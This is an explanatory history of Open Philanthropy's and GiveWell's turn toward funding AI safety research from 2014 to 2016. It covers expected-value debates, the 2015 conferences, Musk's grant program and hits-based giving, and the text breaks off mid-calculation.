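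One of Karnofsky's colleagues at GiveWell doubted that they could affect the far future at all and wanted to relieve suffering now. Karnofsky gave this view some weight and refused to decide the question solely by the larger number of lives at stake in the far future. Open Philanthropy later turned this approach into a policy of dividing its money among different worldviews.

### Five times the present population

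Beckstead joined the discussion by email later in 2014. In the highlights he published, *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he repeated that the far future could matter most even to someone who cared little about creating extra lives, because climate change or a slightly flawed AI might make that entire future 1 percent worse.

Karnofsky thought this was a better argument for broad improvements, such as fighting malaria, than for preventing extinction. Yudkowsky asked how malaria nets could make the long-term future 1 percent better. Karnofsky suggested that an Earth in slightly better condition might handle a strange transition slightly better, but said he had not thought about it much. One reader found it incoherent for him to be so unsure about this and still so confident in the Against Malaria Foundation. The criticism is fair if long-run effects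 are the reason to donate, but Karnofsky also valued the lives the nets would save now.

He told Beckstead that he had not found Bostrom's vast numbers useful. Valuing the prevention of extinction at about five times the world's present population, he said, led to most of the same conclusions. Beckstead first thought that this would make refuges, shelters meant to help some people survive a catastrophe, look like an obviously bad idea. He then tried some numbers. He supposed that there were 10 billion people and a 1 percent risk of doom, and that refuges costing $1 billion would remove a thousandth of that risk:

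*10,000,000,000 × 5 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 500,000 lives*

That comes to $2,000 per life. He concluded that he had been wrong, and that refuges would not look obviously bad on Karnofsky's terms. After looking into real refuges, his best guess was that they would be less effective than this estimate.

The multiplier matters less here than one might expect. Without it, the refuges would save a life for $10,000. One reader preferred a multiplier between 100 and 1,000, which lowers the cost to between $10 and $100. But if refuges remove only a hundred-thousandth of the risk, the cost is $10,000 even with a multiplier of 100. A donor could decide without an exact estimate of the future population, but would need to know much more about refuges.

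Beckstead thought the remaining disagreement was small. He suggested that most outsiders would see it as a dispute between "two highly specific factions of Marxism". Karnofsky disagreed. He thought many ordinary people already considered the far future very important, which was why they supported science. In his view, donors neglected most existential risks because the people who would benefit were too spread out to campaign for themselves.

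They also returned to whether a donor needs to state a probability. Beckstead pointed out that someone who bets against Apple's shares is committed to thinking a huge new success unlikely, even if they have never put a number on it. He had once thought Karnofsky was overlooking this, but he now understood that Karnofsky made his decision by cluster thinking and accepted whatever probability the decision implied.

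### The conference at Google

The disagreement reached a much larger audience after Effective Altruism Global, a conference at Google's campus in Mountain View from July 31 to August 2, 2015. Musk, Bostrom, Russell, Nate Soares of MIRI and the researcher Daniel Dewey appeared on a panel about superhuman AI. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) that he had come away from the conference worried.

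Matthews broadly supported effective altruism. He praised GiveWell's work and the movement's concern for farm animals, and *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* quotes him as saying he first encountered it in 2013. But he thought the movement, once mostly about global poverty, was increasingly about funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

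He suspected that their own interests had influenced them. The movement was very white, very male and full of people from the technology industry, and he wrote that computer science majors had persuaded each other to save the world with computer science. The 2014 survey slightly supports this. Respondents who found the survey through LessWrong were more often male and had higher incomes than those the organizers contacted personally, and more of them supported work on existential risk. But the survey does not show that their backgrounds caused their views.

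Matthews also objected to the way people defended AI research. In a passage reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), he wrote that people often answered his doubts by saying that even a very small chance of reducing the risk would outweigh work on global poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. He thought this reasoning could justify almost anything.

Matthews illustrated the problem with a $1,000 gift to MIRI. If the gift lowered the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it would save an expected 10³⁵ lives, but if it lowered the probability by about 10⁻⁶⁶, it would save practically none. He did not believe anyone understood the risks well enough to tell which number was closer.

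The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that 10⁻⁶⁶ was not a reasonable guess at the probability that a donation would help. For comparison, he imagined an AI researcher being picked up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, all at the moment of switching on a dangerous machine. The researcher had also just won the lottery twice in a row, and Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders had tied in the 2016 presidential election. Multiplying his rough probabilities for these events gives 10⁻⁶⁵, which is ten times as likely as 10⁻⁶⁶.

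Alexander was right that the reduction in risk has to be absurdly small before a health charity is the better choice. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a $1,000 gift that lowers the risk by only 10⁻⁵² saves one life in expectation, which is about as good as GiveWell's 2009 estimate for VillageReach. But this calculation assumes that the gift cannot do harm, so it does not address Matthews's other worry, that more AI research might make a catastrophe more likely.

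Alexander argued that rough figures could still be useful, and cited an 80,000 Hours estimate as an example. It found that a typical doctor in a rich country adds about four years of healthy life a year through medical work, while donating a tenth of a doctor's salary could add 300. The donation would do more good even if the first figure were fifty times too low. Estimates for AI charities are much less certain. Salamon's, for example, could be wrong by enough to make a health charity the better choice.

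Alexander didn't fully follow the calculation himself. He gave less than a third of his donations to charities concerned with existential risk, and called this a "sanity-preserving exception" that he could not justify.

### Whether the case needed tiny probabilities

MIRI said that Matthews had misunderstood its position. In *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), it said that catastrophe from AI was highly probable if people did nothing to prevent it. MIRI would put other problems first if the risk were very unlikely, and it did not want anyone to donate "just in case".

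Part of the confusion came from the panel, where Bostrom said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk. He later told MIRI that he had meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world, not the chance of the catastrophe itself. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

The same distinction applies to money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 billion of research would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points. If every dollar contributed equally, a $1,000 gift would lower the chance by one in ten million. This probability is tiny only because the gift is a tiny part of a large effort with a good chance of working. MIRI compared such gifts to monthly savings for a child's education, not to a series of lottery tickets.

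This is a good reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging, provided the large effort has a good chance of working, but MIRI gave no figure for that chance. A high probability of disaster makes the problem important, but Karnofsky had objected in 2012 that the institute's research might not help to solve it.

Ryan Carey made a similar case in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. He wrote that AI researchers' median forecasts gave even odds of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050. He also argued that people who were unsure whether the research would help should guess a probability closer to 50 percent than to 10⁻⁵⁰. Carey was right that uncertainty alone does not make a probability tiny, but his second argument goes too far, since someone can be very unsure about a small project and still have good reason to think it will probably fail.

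Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism were more concerned about the remark on global poverty. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague wrote that people focused on AI were a minority, and that dismissing the suffering of the poor was indefensible. They added that reducing poverty had lasting effects on education, prosperity and peace, so it was "hardly a 'rounding error'" even for someone who cared mainly about the long term. They were relying on these flow-through effects but did not estimate their size. Someone who believed in 10⁵² future lives could agree with all of this and still think work on AI mattered far more.

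However, a commenter on Carey's post who had been at the conference confirmed Matthews's account of the argument from tiny probabilities, writing that people "definitely used this reasoning". Carey replied that if the argument was annoying people even at Effective Altruism Global, those using it should probably stop.

Karnofsky had noticed the same difference. Some of MIRI's supporters used to tell him that any chance of success was enough, but as he got to know the staff of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute better, he found that they rarely argued this way. They expected to be able to defend fairly high probabilities for the most important scenarios, sometimes at least 1 percent and sometimes at least 10 percent. The January 2014 meeting was one of the conversations that changed his mind.

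Another reader asked Carey for evidence that anyone could change how AI turned out. Carey replied that this was harder to show than the danger. He thought the best achievements so far were some theoretical work at MIRI, Bostrom's popular book, meetings with government officials in Britain and Germany, the support of dozens of AI experts, and millions of dollars from "eccentric billionaires".

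## Elon Musk's gift and Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, 2014 to 2015

Carey's eccentric billionaires almost certainly included Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In January 2015 Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, about six times the total that MIRI lists from the Thiel Foundation. In August Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the program Musk was paying for. Three years earlier, Karnofsky had argued that a gift to MIRI would probably achieve nothing and might do harm. In his 2016 document for Open Philanthropy, he explained how his view of the subject had changed so much.

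### The missing experts

In 2012 Karnofsky had taken the experts' silence about MIRI as a sign of hidden counterarguments, because he assumed that more important topics are more likely to have recognized experts. He therefore expected some group of specialists to be studying the dangers of AI, and MIRI's staff did not look to him like that group.

He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. From what they told him, their colleagues mostly had no interest in MIRI's topics, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious. These colleagues did not necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing the risk.

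This changed what the experts' silence meant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with even odds that MIRI's concerns are sound. Experts would stay silent about a sound concern 10 percent of the time and about an unsound one 90 percent of the time. Given their silence, the probability that the concerns are sound is:

*0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1*

If experts would stay silent 90 percent of the time in both cases, because few of them have studied the question, their silence is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50 percent. Karnofsky could therefore become much more worried about AI without learning anything new about the technology.

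In January 2014 Open Philanthropy began what it called a "shallow investigation" of AI, a brief first look at the cause. Over the next few months its staff talked to three senior computer scientists: Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the write-up of the investigation, includes some of Russell's comments. He did not see how anyone could write a utility function without the risk that the AI would make unacceptable decisions. Teaching the AI through rewards might not help, because somebody would still have to define what earns a reward.

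Karnofsky's colleague Alexander Berger, in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, described the state of the investigation that June. He thought natural disasters were less worrying than new technology. If humanity had a 10 percent chance of dying out every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would be:

*0.9³⁰ = 0.04, or about 4 percent*

People have survived for roughly that long, so the natural risk is probably lower. Recent inventions have no comparable track record. Berger's three leading candidates were biosecurity, research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and AI, in that order. He thought the risk of extreme harm in each area might be 1 percent or more over the next 50 to 100 years, though he called these risks very difficult to quantify.

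Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not seem worried about powerful autonomous machines. He guessed that AI would get less money than the other two causes. Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying he found AI substantially more promising. He considered the stakes large enough to justify work on it "even at a relatively low probability of having impact".

This is a fairly plain expected-value argument. It does not contradict Karnofsky's earlier refusal to act on tiny probabilities, because he thought there was a reasonable possibility that work now would help. But he gave no number for "relatively low", and a grantmaker would need at least a rough one to compare AI with biosecurity.

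### "Superintelligence" and its critics

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* expanded on the danger he had described in 2002, that a machine could destroy humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's book before its release. He thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though Bostrom had put it more clearly and carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. But the book became a bestseller that Musk and Bill Gates endorsed, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) quotes Gates as saying he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

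Karnofsky learned more from the book's reception than from its contents. Any AI researchers with strong unpublished counterarguments had a good reason to publish them once a book about the end of humanity became a bestseller, but he found the criticisms he saw unconvincing. Friends in the field also gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Nobody seemed to use his own distinction between tools and agents, so he thought it less likely that it explained the experts' lack of interest.

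Many of the criticisms appeared in a discussion on the website Edge, which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier opened with an essay, *The Myth Of AI*. He imagined cheap drones that anyone could print at home and use to kill people. He thought it made little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI controlled them, because the danger came from the drones. In his view, worrying about the AI distracted people from the harder political problem of stopping the drones from spreading.

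Lanier's argument works for a weapon that people already know about, but it does not really answer Bostrom's worry that a machine could find ways of getting what it needed that nobody had thought to guard against. GiveWell agreed with Russell that many critics had missed the strongest arguments. These critics discussed conscious machines with hostile emotions, when the more serious concern was a machine that pursues a badly specified objective.

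MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) suggested that some participants probably had not had time to read the book. If so, their weak criticism shows that they had not studied the problem, but it is not strong evidence that no good criticism existed.

Russell's agreement was better evidence because he was a co-author of a leading AI textbook. He accepted that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values. In *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), published by CSER, the Cambridge center that Tallinn had helped to found, he said that nobody needed to prove AI would end humanity, and that a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough. This sounds a little like the reasoning Karnofsky had rejected in MIRI's supporters, except that Russell also asked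 for a convincing argument.

The book and Russell's support mostly raised the donor's estimate of the probability that AI threatens catastrophe, and provided much less evidence about how far a grant could reduce the risk.

### The conference in Puerto Rico

Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it heard that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the subject. The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. Tallinn helped pay for it, and the organizing committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Russell, and researchers from Google and Microsoft. The program in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covers law, jobs and the timing of human-level AI as well as extinction. Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky was on the panel.

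Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks, attended with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised Open Philanthropy on AI. The organizers barred journalists and did not let anyone share another person's remarks without permission. Researchers could therefore speak more freely, but outsiders cannot check which remarks impressed Lempel and Steinhardt.

After the conference, leading machine learning researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". In March Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Its staff now believed that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks and thought useful research could begin immediately. The conference mainly changed their view of how much funding could reduce the risk. In 2012 Karnofsky had doubted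 that such early work would matter later, but now a large part of the field was recommending it.

Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad for signing it to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But the letter and reports from the conference together convinced him that he had been wrong about the hidden counterarguments.

GiveWell went further and argued that if the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without meaning this, they had not thought carefully about the question, which was also a reason to prepare. This argument is a little too convenient, since the letter cannot be evidence for the risk in both cases. The second reason makes more sense as a claim about neglect. If the people best placed to study a danger have not done so, a funder might well pay someone to study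 it, even if the danger turns out to be small.

By early 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He therefore gave much less weight to MIRI's lack of endorsements, which he had once considered the most important fact about it.

### A warmer view of effective altruists

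Karnofsky also changed his mind about the people who had introduced him to the subject. He used to doubt that they had accomplished much, and had found some of them difficult to work with. He enjoyed their way of arguing but worried that enjoying it was a weakness, and he tried to become more like conventionally successful people.

By 2016 he thought they had noticed the importance of AI early and helped get others to take it seriously. Other causes they favored, such as farm animal welfare and biosecurity, also did well on Open Philanthropy's criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Successful people outside the movement often seemed too busy to think carefully about such questions. He was particularly impressed by Carl Shulman, who he thought read the evidence as critically as GiveWell did.

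This affected how far he trusted their estimates. In his 2011 formula, an estimate of 10 has an adjusted value of about 0.1 if its error is 10, and about 1 if its error is 3. A donor who decides that the people behind an estimate are careful can therefore value a project ten times as highly, even though the estimate stays the same.

It is harder to say how independent Karnofsky's new judgment was. He shared a house with Beckstead, and several of his colleagues belonged to the movement. He wrote in his Open Philanthropy document that his social circle had been a factor, but a relatively minor one. People are not very good at judging this kind of influence on themselves. The agreement between the movement and Open Philanthropy about causes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some people belonged to both.

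None of these events changed the third part of the calculation, the value at stake. Karnofsky had accepted since at least 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and he did not credit Bostrom's estimates of the number of future lives with changing his mind.

### Musk's $10 million

The Future of Life Institute announced Musk's gift on January 15, less than two weeks after the conference. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money that day. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, likewise wrote that the widespread agreement among researchers had moved Musk to fund the program.

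The letter alone cannot explain Musk's gift, because he had been warning people about AI in 2014, apparently after reading Bostrom, and was already an adviser to Tallinn's center in Cambridge. The letter more likely persuaded him that there were respectable researchers to fund. In his statement, he appealed to expert opinion, the kind of support Karnofsky had found missing in 2012, and gave no probability and no estimate of what $10 million would achieve.

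According to CSER (2015), most of the money would go to technical research. The Future of Life Institute planned to award about $6 million in the first round, in grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for projects and $500,000 to $1.5 million for new centers on AI policy. In its request for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the institute promised to rate applications by "expected positive impact per dollar". One consideration was the likelihood of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding. With invented numbers, a project with a 10 percent chance of producing something worth 100 units scores 10, while one with a 90 percent chance of producing something worth 5 units scores 4.5.

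The competition used expected-value reasoning to choose among research projects, even if Musk had not visibly used it to choose the cause. Reviewers also had to consider scientific merit, the applicants' qualifications and effects on careers, and they had no common unit for measuring impact, so they probably did not calculate much.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that the institute had received about 300 applications asking for a total of about $100 million. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals, and a panel of scientists ranked these at the end of June. The institute announced 37 winning teams on July 1.

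The winners in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* included Russell, Christiano and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, as well as researchers who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions or recognize unfamiliar situations. A few projects tried to estimate numbers that donors lacked. One team planned to model how the benefit of extra resources for AI safety would depend on when human-level AI arrived and how people built it. Another wanted to estimate the probability of each step towards superintelligence and how much different safeguards would help.

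### The next dollar

After Musk's gift, Karnofsky had a new worry that the cause might stop being neglected just as he saw the case for it, because other people had apparently found the same developments convincing. In March, Open Philanthropy still could not tell how crowded the field was. It made biosecurity its top priority and decided to watch which AI proposals went unfunded.

A large gift can use up the best opportunities, so that later money does less good. But it can also attract people new to the subject, and some of them will have good projects that the first donor cannot afford. Before 2015, a funder who wanted to support mainstream academic research on AI safety would have struggled to find applicants. Musk's program drew about 300 applications in a few weeks.

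Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Amodei, who also joined the review panel. They decided $6 million would leave several promising projects without funding. Around May they told the institute to expect at least $1 million more, and in late June Open Philanthropy's representatives went to the panel meeting to look at the proposals their money would affect. They settled on $1,186,000 because that was enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in the strongest group.

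Open Philanthropy was considering what an additional dollar would achieve. Because Musk was going to pay for the best proposals anyway, the case for giving depended on how good the projects just below the cutoff were and whether anyone else would pay for them. Open Philanthropy could not have judged either from an average like Salamon's eight lives per dollar.

GiveWell thought the program was very unlikely to have funded the extra projects without the grant, because Musk had capped his contribution. He had also required the institute to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made short projects awkward to fund. If the panel chose a one-year project costing $300,000, for example, $1.7 million of the first year's money would be left for three-year projects. Those would use only $1.7 million in each of the next two years, leaving $600,000 that the institute could not spend.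 Open Philanthropy's money came without this restriction, and Lempel also helped spread some of the shorter projects over three years.

Some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere, which lowers the value of the grant. Open Philanthropy was not very concerned about this, because it also wanted the competition as a whole to go well. Good researchers who applied and were turned down might lose interest in AI safety. Keeping them interested is a plausible benefit but very hard to measure, and the same argument could justify almost any grant to a new field.

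The size of the grant is also some evidence of how much good work was available. Applicants had asked for about $100 million, but about $7 million was enough to fund all the proposals the panel liked best. Open Philanthropy's staff had found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's early estimate implied. They explained that the institute was both helping them judge the proposals and asking them for money, so it had a reason to make the applications sound good. A second grant of the same size might have funded much weaker research.

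Open Philanthropy did not publish an estimate of the grant's expected value, but it is possible to work out what it had to achieve. Suppose AI had a 1 percent chance of killing all seven billion people then alive, an expected loss of 70 million lives. To match a charity that saves a life for $1,000, the grant had to save 1,186 lives in expectation:

*1,186 ÷ 70,000,000 = about 1/59,000*

The grant therefore had to remove about one part in 59,000 of the risk. This does not seem absurd for a grant that noticeably enlarged a very small field. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main organizations working on the problem, each had a budget of only about $1 million a year. But nobody could confirm the figure by reading the proposals. Open Philanthropy thought the grant's biggest risk was that the research would turn out not to be useful.

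Personal connections were another possible influence. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former coworker of Beckstead, who took part in decisions about the grant. MIRI had submitted two proposals. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for GiveWell, and his successor, Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell disclosed all of this, and the outside scientists on the panel made favoritism less likely. In such a small field, it would have been hard to find informed people who did not know each other.

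### What the grant paid for

Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after the projects had been running for a year and a half. It mostly avoided naming the projects so that it could be frank without damaging anyone's reputation. About eight of the 37 had been below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to give. Judging by their first annual reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Some of the eight might have been funded even without the grant, because the panel could have cut other budgets to pay for them.

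Amodei himself may have influenced which proposals were funded. He argued for 11 to advance to the second round, and ten did. Four of those eventually won grants, and Open Philanthropy believed they would not have got that far without him.

Dewey, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, gave a rough assessment of the whole program:

| Assessment | Projects |
|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 |
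| Promising enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding directly, and unlikely to have happened otherwise | 9 |
| Policy and strategy work that Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded directly | 6 |
| Work by effective altruists who might well have done something similar anyway | 8 |
| The Center for Applied Rationality, which Open Philanthropy later funded itself, and its summer program | 2 |

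Only 13 of the 37 projects, about a third, were in the first two groups. This is a reasonable result for a first competition in a new field, but the assessment has limits. Dewey had helped run the competition, had not studied the projects in depth, and had little confidence in his judgments. The evidence on the eight marginal projects came from reports by grantees, who naturally wanted to seem successful.

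The Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Open Philanthropy had supplied about a sixth of the money, but it thought its own effect on these wider benefits was probably small because the program would have gone ahead without its grant. Lempel believed taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

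According to the review, Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that some academics would describe their existing research as AI safety without changing it. The institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants who were considering withdrawing thought the grants were too small to justify the effort. Several strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. This may partly explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

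The grant had a clearer effect on Open Philanthropy's own plans. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* says that after spending significant time on the grant, the staff came to believe AI could be suitable for a full-time hire. In September 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* announced that AI had become a higher priority. Dewey began working for Open Philanthropy on a trial basis and surveyed the field to find what else needed money. Musk's gift had not filled the gap, and in 2016 Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* still rated the cause as highly neglected.

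## Open Philanthropy's adoption of hits-based giving and the AI cause in 2016

GiveWell had built its reputation on charities with strong evidence behind them, a standard that AI safety research could not meet. In April 2016, a month before Open Philanthropy explained why AI would be a major priority, Karnofsky published a defense of "hits-based giving," in which a funder supports many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few very large successes to make up for the failures. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would back work with a more than 90 percent chance of failing if its expected value was high enough.

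He asked readers to compare two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing:

*0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 500 deaths prevented*

Both grants cost $2,000 per death prevented, so Karnofsky considered them equally promising. Most funders he had met had strong opinions about whether to take big risks or pay for what already works, but he had no general preference.

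The example assumes that the 10 percent chance of success is known. If the real chance is 1 percent, the risky grant prevents only 50 deaths in expectation, and the funder may take a long time to find out. Twenty grants with a 10 percent chance of success each would all fail about 12 percent of the time, while twenty with a 1 percent chance would all fail about 82 percent of the time. Even a long run of failures would leave some doubt about which kind of grant the funder had been making.

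### The Green Revolution and the pill

Karnofsky's evidence came mostly from the history of philanthropy. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began paying scientists to breed better crops for poor countries. Many people credit the resulting Green Revolution with saving over a billion people from starvation. In the 1950s Katharine McCormick, a biologist and women's rights activist, paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. That research began with a $40,000 check, according to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*. Karnofsky also cited donors who had spent decades building a conservative legal movement in the United States. He chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

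One such success can make up for many failures. If a foundation makes 1,000 grants of $1 million each, and 999 achieve nothing but one saves a million lives, the average cost is still only $1,000 per life. Venture capitalists already invest this way. Karnofsky added that philanthropists are well placed to make such bets because they don't have to earn a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience.

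The weakness of this evidence is that it starts from the successes. Nobody has counted the failed grants, and someone else might have paid for the pill a few years later. Karnofsky's staff had looked through 100 claimed successes. According to his longer account for Open Philanthropy, so many came from a few of the largest foundations that he doubted they were only the lucky survivors of a huge number of attempts. This reply is reasonable, though informal. Another important difference from AI safety is that plant breeders could measure a harvest and doctors could test a pill, but nobody can run a trial of preventing a catastrophe that has not happened.

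### The rules Karnofsky dropped

Karnofsky argued that any rule that would have excluded the Green Revolution was a bad rule for this kind of giving. He therefore dropped several rules that GiveWell's readers might have expected him to keep.

Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence. Good evidence takes years of well-funded work to collect, so a funder that insists on it will mostly fund ideas that others have already explored. It also would not defer to experts. Karnofsky thought it would be a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with him about a subject, but he was willing to take a side where experts disagreed.

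He also stopped expecting to justify every grant fully in public. He feared staff would avoid good grants because the case for them was too complicated to write up. Staff now recommended grants in internal documents, and other people prepared the public versions after decision-makers approved the basic idea. Readers would still learn the main reasons for and against a grant, but the published explanation might not persuade them.

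The change most relevant to AI concerned conflicts of interest. Karnofsky lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and they were among the people whose opinions he valued most. He thought that if he had barred friends from advising him or applying for money, he might have missed the very few projects that would account for most of Open Philanthropy's impact. This is plausible in a small field, but people with ordinary conflicts of interest tend to believe the same about their friends.

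Karnofsky did keep some safeguards. Staff had to disclose relevant relationships to the people making the decision, look for the best counterarguments, and ask colleagues without such ties for their views. They were supposed to understand the most important issues themselves instead of relying on friends. Karnofsky wanted them to consider a project's worst plausible result as well as its best, which accounted for the possible harm that Salamon's formula had left out. He also distinguished bold giving from arrogance, saying that a bold funder admits uncertainty and keeps to ordinary ethics. He thought people convinced of unusual ideas had done a great deal of harm when they let the end justify the means.

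Karnofsky and Tuna had to approve each grant, though they hoped over time to defer to whichever staff member knew a cause best. Karnofsky thought that compromises among many people usually produce defensible grants but rarely extraordinary ones.

### Whether this contradicted the 2011 post

In a 2011 post, Karnofsky had warned donors against taking expected values literally, and GiveWell had defended its preference for strong evidence over a high apparent expected value. For Open Philanthropy's grants, he now gave up that preference. But he had objected only to trusting rough calculations, not to maximizing expected value as a goal, and he still thought that funders often could not quantify a grant's expected value. Relying on judgment wasn't new either, since he had acknowledged in the 2011 post that intuition already played a heavy part in GiveWell's decisions.

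The Bayesian adjustment of 2011 and hits-based giving conflict over how common enormous successes are. The adjustment used a prior that made them almost impossible, but hits-based giving works only if they happen often enough to make up for the failures. Karnofsky's reading of history had in effect given him a different prior.

Karnofsky had also changed his mind about what makes an estimate trustworthy. GiveWell's charities earned trust mainly through evidence that outsiders could check. In his ideal case for a hit, a trusted staff member with deep knowledge of a field is excited about someone whose approach few others appreciate, and has good answers when he asks what could go wrong. Outsiders can't check much of this, and if the staff member has poor judgment, the funder may not find out for decades.

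### Less faith in feedback loops

Later that year, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why he had become more hopeful about such projects. He had been pessimistic about any project without a feedback loop, meaning the chance to try something, see how it goes, make small adjustments and try again many times. He thought any one person's reasoning was very unreliable, and that good ideas mostly came from trial and error or from competition among many attempts. He had started GiveWell partly to give charities the feedback they lacked. AI safety had seemed to him an especially bad case of relying on argument alone.

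Karnofsky concluded from history that he had taken this too far. Bell Labs, Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and the US defense research agency DARPA had all produced great value with little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple premises to positions that most people of his time rejected, including the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalization of homosexual acts. Karnofsky also thought that long-range predictions about technology had been right often enough to make forecasting worth trying.

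Prescient thinkers are easy to find in hindsight because people forget most of those who were wrong. Karnofsky tried to allow for this by checking whether famous scientists had been badly wrong outside their own subjects. He found some cases, but fewer than he expected. This check is better than none, but famous scientists are not a random sample of people with bold theories.

By September 2016 he was paying more attention to arguments that were simple, had no clear flaws and made many people uncomfortable. He had once expected investigation to show that such arguments were wrong, but now took them seriously until somebody found a flaw. He still would not act on one without investigating it thoroughly. He also thought that effective altruists, including those who had impressed him most, continued to give feedback loops too little weight.

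### What stayed with GiveWell

Karnofsky wrote in April that Open Philanthropy was mainly for major philanthropists, who had time to study a question in depth, and that its explanations would not always give other people enough reason to trust it. He considered it highly defensible for anyone with very little time to think about giving to support GiveWell's top charities instead of anything more speculative.

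In the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said the two organizations had "opposite philosophies" in some ways. GiveWell looked for proven programs and could explain its whole case online, while Open Philanthropy looked for risky and often long-term projects that no other funder was in a position to support. Donors who followed GiveWell's recommendations in 2016 were therefore still paying for programs such as mosquito nets and cash transfers, and the money for AI came from Good Ventures.

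Open Philanthropy said at a 2017 event that 2016 was the first year its giving reached a high level, at over $100 million excluding gifts to GiveWell's charities. The comparable figure for 2015 was under $20 million.

### Spreading the money across worldviews

In *Worldview Diversification*, published in December, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy did not pick the best cause and put everything into it, as a funder seeking the highest expected value might. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor one kind of giving, such as the belief that the far future matters most or that chickens matter nearly as much as humans.

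His example with chickens shows how much can depend on such beliefs. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25 percent better, the result is:

*200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years per dollar, or one cent each*

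The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as the nets if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, and no good if hens don't matter. A risk-neutral donor who gives the first view only a 1 percent chance of being right would still fund the campaigns, because their expected good is 100 times that of the nets.

Karnofsky's main answer was that money has diminishing returns. In a cause like AI or farm animal welfare, he guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the best is five times as good as each of the others. If an equal share of the budget does one unit of good in each of the nine weaker causes, the two strategies compare like this:

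- everything in the best cause: *5 × 2 = 10 units*
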